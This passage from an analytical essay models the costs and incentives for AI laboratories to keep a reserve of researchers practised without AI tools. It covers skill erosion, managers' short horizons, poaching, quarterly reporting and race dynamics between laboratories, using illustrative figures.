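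Giving everyone a little practice instead could easily be a waste. *Three Ceilings* (2026) models firms that keep human experts for the cases in which AI fails, using the same equation for skill as Singh and colleagues. In the model, a firm's best policy is either to involve people just enough to maintain their skill or to give up on maintaining it. With any less involvement, skill eventually falls to the same floor as with none. The choice would be less stark in reality, because people differ and some practice surely delays the loss. Still, a laboratory with a small budget should probably train a few people properly.

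### Getting the AI tools back sooner

A small reserve could be valuable if it shortened the withdrawal. Suppose that 2,000 researchers have an uplift of 2 and fall to half their practised output when they lose AI. The laboratory then gains about 8 researcher-years for each day it cuts from the withdrawal. With one withdrawal every five years, the 50-person reserve breaks even if it brings the tools back 30 days sooner.

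This benefit grows with uplift, because better tools are worth more to recover. To be worth keeping, the reserve has to save 41 days at an uplift of 5, and never more than 46 at any higher uplift. The gain needed from unassisted research, by contrast, grows without limit as uplift rises.

A repair crew of 10 would have to save only six to nine days to be worth keeping. This is the most persuasive case for a reserve on research grounds, but it supports a reserve much smaller than 50 people. If an older model can fill in during four out of five withdrawals, even the crew of 10 would have to save 30 to 46 days each time it is needed.

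Nobody knows whether a crew could save that much time. OpenAI used AI agents to find weaknesses before it ended its September pause, and that work might have taken far longer without them. But the length of a withdrawal may depend on an official investigation or a court, in which case a faster repair would not shorten it.

### Making a shutdown believable

The largest possible benefit of a reserve is that a laboratory able to work without AI may be readier to switch off a dangerous system. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that the laboratory ought to switch one off, and that a reserve raises the chance that it does so in time by 5 percentage points. A reserve costing $100 million a year then breaks even if acting in time would avoid $200 billion of harm. These inputs are guesses, but AI safety researchers do worry about disasters of that size. The laboratory bears the whole cost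 of the reserve, although most of the harm would fall on people outside it.

The 5 percentage points are the weakest of these guesses. In 2026 OpenAI paused its most capable models and Anthropic postponed a training run, and neither had announced a reserve. Managers who would pause anyway don't need a reserve to persuade them. A reserve might matter more in the third month of a pause than in the first week, when the delay has done little harm, but there has been no such case to learn from.

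Governments and rivals would also need some reason to believe that the laboratory could manage without its tools. Insurers face a similar difficulty. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) argues that more insurance cover for AI liability helps buyers recognise firms that have preserved human skill only if insurers inspect how people at those firms work with AI. A list of 50 names would also prove little. A laboratory would be more convincing if it switched off its AI tools in front of outside inspectors and had the reserve restart a training run by hand.

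## How quarterly results, short horizons and poaching act on the reserve

Even without rivals, a laboratory could decide that a reserve is worth its cost and still drop it a year or two later. The managers who pay for the reserve see the cost in their own results, and they may have left before anyone needs the reserve. The people they train may also leave for other employers.

### A manager who plans three years ahead

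Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model how a planning horizon affects skill. Someone chooses how much of a worker's job to do with AI. More AI raises output now, but the worker practises less and loses skill, which lowers output later. If a is the amount of AI use and S is the worker's skill, both between 0 and 1, output is

(1 − a)S + (b + cS − a)a

The first part is what the worker does unaided. The second is what AI adds. Here b is the same whoever uses the tool, cS depends on the user's judgement, and the −a inside the brackets is there because people hand over the easiest tasks first. Skill moves towards 1 − a at a rate κ, so someone who uses AI for half the work ends up with half their potential skill.

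In their example, Caosun and Aral use illustrative values that do not come from data, setting b at 0.8, c at 1.3 and κ at 0.3. A worker planning a ten-year career discounts the future at 0.10 a year, chooses AI use of 0.14 and keeps skill at 0.86. A manager who expects to stay three years discounts at 0.33 a year, so a result one year away counts for about 28% less than the same result today. This manager sets AI use at 0.26, and the worker's skill falls to 0.75.

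The table adds two shorter horizons and the effect on output. Everything except the AI use and skill in the first two rows is illustrative arithmetic from the same equations. The worker starts with full skill and would have an output of 1 without AI.

| Planning horizon (discount rate) | AI use | Long-run skill | Output at first | Long-run output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years (0.10) | 0.14 | 0.86 | 1.13 | 0.99 |
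| Three years (0.33) | 0.26 | 0.75 | 1.22 | 0.94 |
| One year (1.0) | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.27 | 0.86 |
| One quarter (4.0) | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.29 | 0.79 |

Under the three-year manager, output jumps 22% but eventually settles 6% below where it started. If AI use stays fixed, output doesn't fall below its old level for about five years, so the manager leaves with a good record. Warning the manager makes no difference, because Caosun and Aral assume the manager already knows exactly how much skill the worker will lose. They call the result an augmentation trap if the worker's lifetime payoff is lower than it would have been without AI.

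The speed at which skill changes matters as much as the horizon. With κ at 0.3, a worker who stops using AI takes about 2.3 years to recover half of the lost skill. If that took three months instead, the effects of AI use on skill would appear soon enough to influence the manager's choice. With the same equations, the manager would then choose AI use of 0.08 and leave skill at 0.92, close to the 0.95 the worker would choose.

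### Why patience may not be enough

In these examples, AI raises a fully skilled worker's output by 13% to 29%, whereas uplift at a frontier laboratory is probably a factor of 2 to 5. Raising b from 0.8 to 3 brings the model closer to such a laboratory. AI then multiplies output by up to 3.3 when skill is intact, and even when all skill has gone, output is twice what it would be without AI. In this illustrative case, the ten-year worker and the three-year manager both use AI for everything, and skill falls to zero.

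A longer horizon therefore protects skill only if the skill still has some use. In Caosun and Aral's model, AI is always available, so nobody ever needs to work without it. If a laboratory only gave its managers longer contracts, they might still see no reason to pay for a reserve. The laboratory would also have to hold them accountable for what happens if AI tools are withdrawn.

The model may also overestimate the harm from ordinary AI use. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that it assumes using AI always reduces skill, which rules out tools that teach, and that it leaves out new skills such as directing agents.

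### Giving hard work to unaided juniors

*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026), a working paper, extends the model from one worker to a firm with senior and junior staff. AI does some of the firm's tasks well, and only seniors can do the others to full quality. Juniors become seniors by practising on the tasks that AI does not cover. If the firm gives all of those tasks to seniors, juniors spend their time on work that AI largely does for them, and too few of them learn enough to replace the seniors who retire.

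The model's remedy is to have juniors do a fifth of the uncovered work without AI, which is similar to an AI-free reserve for junior staff. The table shows the share of the firm's work that goes undone or is lost to poor quality in several of Catrinescu's scenarios.

| Scenario | Work lost in 2035 | Work lost in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year manager | 1.5% | 9.1% |
| Three-year manager, a fifth of uncovered work to unaided juniors | 4.1% | 4.7% |
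| Ten-year horizon | 0.8% | 5.7% |
| Stronger and more autonomous AI | 5.8% | 26.0% |
| Stronger and more autonomous AI, a fifth of uncovered work to unaided juniors | 5.2% | 9.6% |

A manager judged on current output would reject the policy, because under it the firm loses 2.6 percentage points more of its work in 2035 and doesn't get the saving of 4.4 points until 2050. For a team that began with about ten seniors and fourteen juniors, pay in 2035 is €1.44 million with the policy and €1.38 million without it. The team also loses €76,000 of work with the policy, instead of €26,000. It is about €110,000 worse off that year, and its accounts don't show that it is training its future seniors.

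More patient people might also reject the policy. If we compare just those two years, it is worthwhile only at a discount rate below about 3.5% a year. Many companies expect a higher return from ordinary investments, so rejecting the policy doesn't by itself prove that a manager is short-sighted.

The last two rows are more relevant to a frontier laboratory and more encouraging. With stronger and more autonomous AI, juniors who always use it stop developing altogether, and the firm soon runs short of seniors. The policy then makes the loss smaller both by 2035 and by 2050. But 2035 is still far beyond a manager's three-year horizon.

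These percentages depend heavily on assumptions. Catrinescu took the size of AI's productivity gains from published experiments, but assumed juniors' starting skill, the skill needed to be a senior, the retirement rate and the share of tasks that AI covered in 2022. No data series measures how quickly AI companies extend that share, so Catrinescu assumed that too. The model also holds wages and demand fixed. It gives a reason to expect the cost of training to come before the benefit, but the dates could easily be wrong by a decade.

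### What a firm would pay for fallback skill

Singh and colleagues' model does include AI failures. Earlier sections used their equation for keeping skill steady. They also work out how much skill a profit-seeking firm would choose to keep over two periods. In the second period, the firm leaves everything it can to the AI and stops involving any worker less capable than the AI, because the worker's skill could not be useful later.

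In the first period, involving the worker lowers output while the AI is functioning. In return, the firm has a better fallback in the second period. Singh and colleagues find that the firm should keep building skill until

B(φπ₁ + γ)(Rπ₂ − w) = Rδ

R is the revenue from a fully productive worker, and δ is how much an involved worker affects output while the AI is functioning. The AI's failure rates in the two periods are π₁ and π₂, and φ and γ are the rates of learning and erosion. B is today's value of a dollar in the next period, and w is the extra wage a slightly more skilled worker earns. The left side is the benefit of involving the worker a little more, and the right side is the output lost by doing so.

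Even if extra skill did not raise wages, the firm would pay for it only if B(φπ₁ + γ)π₂ were greater than δ. In one of their examples, φ is 0.5, γ is 0.3 and δ is 0.05. As an illustration, suppose a period lasts a year and the failure rate stays the same. With those values, a firm that discounts at 0.10 invests in fallback skill only if the AI fails more than about 15% of the time. The threshold rises to about 18% for a firm that discounts at 0.33.

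Patient and impatient firms differ little here. A laboratory that loses its AI tools for three months every five years is without them 5% of the time. On these numbers, it would pay nothing for fallback skill even if it did not discount the future. The calculation leaves out the two better reasons for a reserve, quicker repairs and timelier shutdowns, but neither would raise a manager's output in a normal year.

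### Poaching and general skill

Gary Becker argued in 1962 that employers have little reason to pay for general skill, meaning skill that is just as useful to other employers. In a competitive market, other firms would pay a trained worker more. The firm that provided the training has to match that wage or lose the worker, so it gets no return on the training. Workers therefore pay for general training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn. A firm and its workers share the cost only when the skill is specific to that firm.

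The ability to do research without AI is a general skill. In Becker's solution, trainees cover the cost of general training by accepting low pay, because they expect higher pay later. That probably wouldn't work here, because few employers are likely to pay extra for unaided skill before a withdrawal. The laboratory would therefore have to pay for the training itself.

For the same reason, rivals are unlikely to poach people for their unaided skill. They are more likely to want reserve members for being good researchers, and those members might have left anyway. Much of what members learn is also specific to the laboratory, such as how its training runs start and stop. Labour economists Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed in the 1990s that firms will pay even for general training if other employers can't easily see or reward the result, and unaided research skill seems to fit that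 description.

Poaching would still raise the cost. Suppose a new member of a 50-person reserve spends six months learning the laboratory's systems. If 10% of members leave each year, their replacements spend 2.5 person-years learning, which costs $3.75 million at the central pay figure. If 30% leave, the cost is $11.25 million. The extra $7.5 million is a tenth of the reserve's annual pay, which is hardly a reason to close the reserve. A crew of ten would be more vulnerable, because losing three people at once could leave nobody who understood a particular system.

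Singh and colleagues found that workers' freedom to change firms can raise or lower investment in skill. They model two identical firms that pay the same market wage, so each can attract workers only by offering a job that builds more skill. If workers care little about building skill, each firm invests less than it would if they could not leave, as Becker would expect. If workers care a lot, a firm may invest even in the last period, when it would invest nothing if they could not leave. A firm whose workers can't leave concentrates its training on the least skilled, who are the cheapest to bring up to a usable level. If workers can leave, it may instead concentrate on people whose skill is close to the AI's, who are probably the ones a repair crew needs.

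Mobility could therefore help maintain a reserve if researchers wanted the practice. Caosun and Aral similarly describe a software engineer in a city with many employers who resists any way of working that erodes the coding ability other firms would pay for. But if researchers expect AI-free work to hurt their job prospects, mobility makes them avoid it.

Singh and colleagues also give an example in which one firm pays to build workers' skill and another benefits when workers move. The firm that pays for the training earns 7.47 per worker, about 3% less than the other firm's 7.73. The AI in this example fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, so the size of the gap can't be applied to a frontier laboratory.

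### What quarterly results do to long-term spending

Quarterly results also push listed companies to think short term, because investors see how they are doing every three months. In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) argues that capital markets reward quick gains more reliably than spending on apprenticeships, spare capacity or institutional memory. Rohde also argues that managers see plausible AI output and conclude that the firm can do without the people who understand the work. The paper is conceptual and measures neither effect, but a reserve would be easy to cut on such reasoning, since it looks most redundant when AI is working well.

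Research on corporate finance provides better evidence. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). If their company were about to miss an earnings target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% said they would delay a new project even if the delay cost the company some value. The case was hypothetical, but the executives probably had little reason to exaggerate, since these answers reflect poorly on them.

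Stephen Terry found signs of this behaviour in company accounts. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023) reports that firms which just meet analysts' profit forecasts grow their research spending more slowly, and innovate less afterwards, than firms which just miss. Managers who just miss are paid less. Terry estimates that the pressure to meet forecasts slows economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year but raises the average firm's value by about 1%, because it stops managers from spending on projects that benefit mainly themselves. A shareholder might reasonably ask whether an AI-free reserve is one of those projects.

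The evidence that listed companies are short-sighted in general is weaker. Steven Kaplan, a finance professor, pointed out in 2018 that critics had made this complaint for decades, yet American corporate profits were near record highs. If companies had been neglecting their future since the 1980s, profits should have suffered by then. Naomi Feldman and colleagues found in 2021, using American tax returns, that listed firms invested more than similar private ones, especially in research. Some firms also pay for future skill. Catrinescu cites IBM's plan to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure future senior staff.

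These findings are compatible, because a company can spend heavily on research overall and still cut something small in a bad quarter. Investors can see the value of a new model, but the benefit of a reserve may never appear in the accounts.

The reserve raises a laboratory's reported costs only if the laboratory hires extra people to staff it. Fifty extra hires at $1.5 million each reduce reported profit by $37.5 million every six months, because accounting rules treat their pay as an immediate expense and not as an investment in skill. Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of 2026 was $693 million, according to International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*, so these hires would have increased it by about 5%. Moving existing researchers into the reserve adds nothing to reported costs, so it looks better in quarterly results, even though it usually loses more research.

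### Who could force Anthropic or OpenAI to cut it

Anthropic made its registration statement public on October 26, 2026, and plans to list on Nasdaq at a reported value of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). Trading was expected to start before Thanksgiving, November 26, according to press reports at the time.

OpenAI filed to go public in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would not list in 2026. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that he gave AI safety as the reason, and that the market expects a listing by early 2027. The delay shows that a laboratory can put off the stock market's demands, although falling share prices also gave OpenAI an ordinary reason to wait.

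Outside shareholders will have little formal power over Anthropic. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, held by a company whose members are the seven founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. New investors therefore could not vote out the managers for keeping a reserve. But they could sell their shares, which could lower the value of the large amount of stock that managers and staff own.

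Both companies are public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This gives directors legal room to pay for a reserve, but outsiders have almost no way to make them do so, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these interests.

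A manager who wanted to defend the expense could cite the risk warnings in Anthropic's filing. Anthropic told investors that damages from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large to insure. It also warned that AI-assisted research could advance its models faster than its safety measures, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*. The company could present a reserve as a modest response to a risk it has already disclosed.

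Anthropic will report its earnings every quarter once it is listed, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*. That interval may lengthen, because in September 2025 President Trump called for companies to report every six months, and the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which sets the rules, said it would propose a change.

Research is mixed on whether more frequent reporting reduces investment. A 2018 study by Arthur Kraft and colleagues found that American companies cut investment when they began to report more often in the mid-twentieth century. In Britain, regulators introduced a form of quarterly reporting in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014, and a 2017 study by Robert Pozen and colleagues found no clear effect on investment from either change. Most British companies kept reporting quarterly after the requirement ended.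 Half-yearly reports would probably make little difference to a reserve that costs about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue.

### Why release dates may press harder than quarters

Releasing a new model takes researchers' time, and so does keeping a reserve. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 to keep up with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Saini and Wang, even though Anthropic's chief executive had called on the industry to slow the release of new capabilities. Customers add to the pressure to keep up. Two of them provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many large clients have no long-term contract, according to the company's prospectus. These clients could move their work to a better model soon after it appeared.

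A laboratory can meet a deadline by borrowing people from the reserve without abolishing it. Suppose a laboratory releases four major models a year and calls its 50 reserve members back to AI-assisted work for the last six weeks before each release. They would miss 24 weeks of practice a year, or 46% of it, while the budget still showed a full reserve. A monthly AI-free day is even easier to postpone, because nobody has to change jobs.

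Managers would gain little time. On the earlier estimates, a 50-person unit delays research by four or five days a year, which would make each of four annual releases about a day late. But the people under pressure see 50 capable colleagues working slowly during the busiest month of the year, and they may not care that the average delay is short.

No study has compared the pressure from release dates with the pressure from quarterly reports. Release dates seem likely to do more damage to a reserve of existing staff, and quarterly results to a reserve of extra hires. Laboratories sometimes accept delays. Anthropic postponed a training run in November because of a safety concern it could already see, but keeping a reserve means giving up time when nothing appears to be wrong.

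### Rules and rankings that reward AI use

Some employers now make AI use part of the job. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that he expected everyone to use AI and would add questions about it to performance reviews. Anthropic's Claude Code team, as described earlier, requires its members to use their own tool.

Such rules can help a firm by getting people past the tedious stage of learning a useful tool, which they might otherwise avoid. The rules become a problem when managers treat using the tool as a goal in itself.

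In Catrinescu's simulation, a firm that requires AI for at least 90% of everyone's work loses 8.4% of its work in 2035 and 23% in 2050. A firm without the rule, run by a manager with a three-year horizon, loses 1.5% and 9.1%. The wage bill in 2035 is 18% lower than in 2022 with the rule and 21% lower without it. The rule leaves the firm with higher costs and fewer future senior staff because it makes people use AI even where it doesn't help.

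A leaderboard that ranks staff by how much they use the laboratory's models can do similar damage without any formal rule, because reserve members come last however good their work is. A target for the volume of code has nearly the same effect. Members could respond by leaving an agent running on something unimportant, or by quietly using AI in their practice hours. Workers can also be more impatient than their managers. Caosun and Aral note that someone whose promotion depends on this quarter's output has a good reason to let their skills fade.

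A laboratory could leave scheduled practice out of these rankings, test people's unaided work from time to time, and count the results in their reviews. Caosun and Aral suggest tying part of managers' pay to how their staff's skills develop over several years, as companies already delay stock awards. Pay that depends only on the share price would not reward managers for developing those skills, even if it took years to vest, because the share price is a poor measure of who can work without AI.

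Some firms already have rules that protect practice. Singh and colleagues cite the oil company Shell, which requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI on it. Catrinescu goes further and suggests a tool that reveals its answer only after the person has attempted the task. The firm could then use the AI's version, so the practice would take some time but would not lower the quality of what the firm delivers. This would suit routine work better than repairs during a withdrawal of AI tools, when there may be no reliable AI answer to reveal.

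## How a race between laboratories acts on the reserve

A laboratory with patient managers and loyal staff might still drop its reserve because of its rivals. The reserve slows its research a little, and a competitor without one could release the next leading model first. If that competitor fails to switch off a dangerous system in time, the laboratory that kept its reserve may suffer too.

### A game with two laboratories

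Suppose two equally capable laboratories each choose whether to keep a 50-person reserve of existing staff. The assumptions are illustrative, and all sums are per year:

- The reserve costs a laboratory $100 million in lost research, whichever laboratory is ahead.
- Leading the field is worth $10 billion more than coming second. That is about 15% of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.
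- If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of leading. If only one cuts its reserve, it gains nine days, the upper limit estimated earlier, and its chance rises to 50.55%. The extra 0.55 percentage points are worth $55 million.
- Each missing reserve adds $600 million of expected harm, because the laboratory is less ready to switch off a dangerous system. Of this, $120 million falls on that laboratory, $120 million on its rival and $360 million on everyone else. The rival suffers because a disaster could bring new restrictions on the whole industry or frighten away customers.

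The earlier guess was that a reserve has a 0.05% chance each year of preventing a disaster. At that rate, $600 million of expected harm corresponds to a disaster costing $1.2 trillion.

The table gives one laboratory's result in millions of dollars, compared with what it would have if both kept their reserves.

| | Rival keeps its reserve | Rival cuts its reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory keeps its reserve | 0 | −175 |
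| Laboratory cuts its reserve | +35 | −140 |

Each laboratory does $35 million better by cutting its reserve, whatever its rival does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both cut and lose $140 million each, although both would have preferred that both keep their reserves. The $360 million that falls on everyone else does not affect either choice.

More generally, let C be the cost of the reserve, G the value of the extra chance of leading, and H the harm that each laboratory suffers from each missing reserve. A laboratory cuts its reserve when

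H < C + G

and both would rather that both kept theirs when 2H > C. With these numbers, the laboratories are in the trap if H is between $50 million and $155 million. If H is below $100 million, a laboratory would cut its reserve even without a race, because the reserve costs it more than it saves it. Between $100 million and $155 million, only the race makes it cut.

The next table shows the results under different assumptions. In the last row, a crew of ten costs a fifth as much as the full reserve and prevents half as much harm.

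| Change to the example | Gain from cutting ($ million) | What the laboratories do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | Both cut, and each loses 140 |
| Delay of 4.5 days instead of 9 | 8 | Both cut, and each loses 140 |
| Delay of 1.5 days | −11 | Both keep |
| Leading is worth $100 billion | 530 | Both cut, and each loses 140 |
| H is $180 million | −25 | Both keep |
| H is $20 million | 135 | Both cut, and each gains 60 |
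| Crew of ten | −29 | Both keep |

The incentive to cut disappears if the delay is short, if the laboratory bears more of the harm itself, or if the reserve is small. The earlier estimate of the delay was 1.5 days for a laboratory whose researchers are short of computing power. An H of $20 million corresponds to a disaster costing $200 billion, the figure used earlier to test whether a reserve could pay for itself. With H at that level, both laboratories are better off without reserves, so they face no dilemma with each other, but their interests conflict with the public's.

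If a laboratory staffs the reserve with 50 people it would not otherwise have employed, its AI-assisted research continues at nearly the same pace, so G is close to zero. The net cost in the earlier pay example was $25 million, so the laboratory would keep this reserve if H exceeded that amount.

### How much nine days are worth in a race

The game depends on how much a short head start raises a laboratory's chance of leading. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a formula in which each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of leading a rival by e^κ. It sets κ at 0.075, so a one-month head start multiplies the odds by 1.08 and a one-year head start by 2.5. A nine-day head start, about 0.3 months, raises an even chance to 50.55%.

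Gan set κ without measuring it, using the value at which three racing laboratories would put half of their computing power into research if developing AI at full speed had a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If that chance were 25%, the laboratories would have less to fear from racing, so a much weaker temptation would produce the same speed. On Gan's figures, κ would be about 0.01. Nine days would then be worth about $7 million in the game instead of $55 million, and both laboratories would keep their reserves.

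But nine days could be worth far more. If two laboratories are each equally likely to finish on any day of a given year, a nine-day head start raises a laboratory's chance of finishing first by about 2.5 percentage points, which is worth $250 million. The plausible values of G therefore differ by a factor of more than 30, and nobody has evidence that would narrow the range much.

We can also use Gan's model without assigning a value to leadership. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake, and each laboratory weighs its own delay against the risk that the delay removes. In an illustrative calculation, a racing laboratory would accept a nine-day delay only if it raised the industry's chance of avoiding catastrophe by at least 0.8%. If all three laboratories accepted the same delay, none would lose ground, and each reserve would have to contribute only about 0.025%.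 The earlier guess of 0.05% lies between these thresholds, so on that guess the laboratories would choose to have reserves if they decided jointly but drop them if they decided separately. With the 25% chance of catastrophe, a racing laboratory would still need an increase of about 0.17%.

A laboratory that keeps its reserve anyway should not expect rivals to follow. In Gan's main case, rivals do not respond to a little restraint. But if one laboratory slows drastically, to the pace that would be best for the industry, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%. That achieves 27% of the risk reduction that would result if all three laboratories slowed to that pace.

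### Earlier models of racing and safety

Most of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity e, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

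Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth s × e. The gain is therefore εse/μ. The cost is that the team is less safe when it wins, which happens once in n times, so it loses ε/n. Setting the two equal gives

s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if μ is at least en. With two teams, μ at 1 and complete enmity, both choose s = 0.5, and there is a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 80%. If two teams have only half as much enmity, both choose complete safety.

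A reserve is a much weaker precaution than the ones in this model, where a team without any safety is certain to cause a disaster. Suppose again that nine days raise the chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points. Two completely hostile teams would then keep their reserves only if a missing reserve raised the winner's chance of disaster by at least about 5 percentage points. A reserve is very unlikely to make that much difference. If rivals cared more about a safe outcome than about who achieved it, they would keep their reserves for a smaller reduction in risk.

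Later models let developers divide a budget between safety and performance. The summary *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* calls this trade-off a "safety tax" because money spent on safety is not available for performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably increase safety if their competitors are nearly as careful. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users test whether breakthroughs in safety always lead to safer systems. The post *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough.

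Developers who feel safer may go faster. In Gan's model, when every laboratory raises safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, the risk of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%, because the laboratories also raise their research share from 50% to 75%. A reserve could have a similar effect if it makes managers more willing to hand work to AI.

### The layoff trap

Companies can fall into the same kind of trap when they cut jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm keeps all the savings from its own layoffs, but the workers it dismisses have less to spend, which reduces the revenue of every firm in the sector. With N equal firms, each bears only 1/N of the demand lost through its own layoffs, so it automates a task if the saving s exceeds ℓ/N, where ℓ is the total loss of demand.

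Suppose that automating a task saves $60 and destroys $100 of demand. A firm with no competitors would not do it. If two firms split the lost demand equally, each loses only $50 from its own decision and gains $10, so both automate. Each then saves $60 but loses $100, because the other's layoffs also cost it $50. In the simplest version of the model, where every task is equally easy to automate, both firms replace all their workers.

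The firms in the model share a loss of consumer demand, whereas laboratories without reserves share a loss of safety. The comparison is useful because the firms know exactly what harm will follow and still cause it. Warning laboratories about lost skill would not be enough to free them from such a trap. Non-binding agreements do not help either, because each firm gains by breaking its promise whatever the others do. If only some firms cooperate, they consider the harm they do to each other but not the harm they do to the rest.

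Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that better AI makes the trap worse. If AI raises output as well as cutting costs, each firm automates more in the hope of taking customers from its rivals, but these gains cancel out when every firm does the same. This effect should be weaker for a reserve, because the delay cannot exceed nine days a year however good the AI tools become.

The model is also simpler than a race between laboratories. Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* that the model covers a single period, so no firm can respond to what another did earlier. Laboratories compete repeatedly and are few enough to watch one another.

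### If laboratories can see each other's reserves

Keeping a reserve can be worthwhile when laboratories compete repeatedly. Suppose each laboratory in the game keeps its reserve until it discovers that the other has cut, and then cuts its own for good. A laboratory that cuts in secret gains $35 million a year until its rival finds out, and loses $140 million a year afterwards. Cutting in secret is worthwhile only if the laboratory's yearly discount rate is more than four times the yearly chance of discovery.

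The chance of discovering that the reserve is missing may be low. If only a full withdrawal of AI tools would expose this, and one comes every five years on average, the chance is 20% a year. A manager who plans three years ahead, discounting at 33%, would keep the reserve. If a withdrawal comes every 20 years, the same manager would cut it. A laboratory can see a rival's new model on the day it appears, but it can't easily see whether the rival has 50 people practising without AI.

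*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a more realistic version of this problem, in which two firms can race, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, both can hold back without a government telling them to, because each fears the disaster and knows that the other does too. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

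Whether a laboratory keeps its reserve can depend on whether its rival does. Suppose that a single missing reserve causes all the harm, a second adds nothing, and the laboratory's loss from that harm, H, is $200 million. If the rival keeps its reserve, the laboratory would gain $155 million by cutting its own but lose $200 million, so it keeps the reserve. If the rival has already cut, the harm will happen anyway, so the laboratory gains $155 million by cutting too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a catastrophe hurts every competitor equally, whoever causes it. The harm then cancels out of their decisions about when to deploy, and even an enormous catastrophe does not deter them.

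Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues seem to find the opposite. For two completely hostile teams with μ set to 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. But their teams compete only once and choose their precautions in advance, so neither can respond when the other cuts corners. For laboratories that compete for years, it would probably help to reveal which ones have a working reserve, but not how close each is to its next model.

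The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, could help with this. It provides for external auditors, who could ask a laboratory to demonstrate its reserve. But as Gan notes, the accord does not require companies to publish the results, so a rival might learn nothing.

Customers could also punish a laboratory for a missing reserve. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which a developer that ignores safety may be found out, and then nobody adopts its products. If the yearly chance of discovery is 5%, losing $700 million of business would cancel the $35 million gain from cutting the reserve. That loss is only about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, but few customers would be likely to leave over a reserve they had never heard of.

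### Nine days and a seven-week lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lead in AI capability lasted a median of about seven weeks before changing hands. The reserve takes nine days over a whole year, so it takes a little over a day within a seven-week lead.

A laboratory can probably absorb the delay from keeping its researchers practised without AI tools. Its release dates usually depend much more on whether a training run succeeds, when new chips arrive and how long testing takes. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining used up most of a typical lead at once. A laboratory that loses first place by a day also has a good chance of regaining it a few weeks later.

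The delay from keeping a reserve can accumulate. If a laboratory keeps its reserve and an equally good rival does not, it falls 49 days behind, the length of a typical lead, after about five and a half years. At the middle estimate of four or five days a year, this takes about 11 years. Laboratories copy one another's methods, so a gap that small is unlikely to last that long. The reserve is one of several safety measures that slow a laboratory down, alongside pauses and monitoring. A manager who has to save time may cut the reserve because its loss would be the hardest to notice.

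Frequent changes of leader also give managers many occasions to reconsider the reserve. Suppose a laboratory reviews its reserve every seven weeks and has a 5% chance of cutting it each time. The reserve then has about a 68% chance of lasting one year and a 15% chance of lasting five. If a full withdrawal of AI tools comes every five years on average, the laboratory will probably have paid for a reserve and then cut it before needing it. This risk comes from the number of reviews, so it would be the same even if the reserve delayed research by only a day.

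Experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a participant forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

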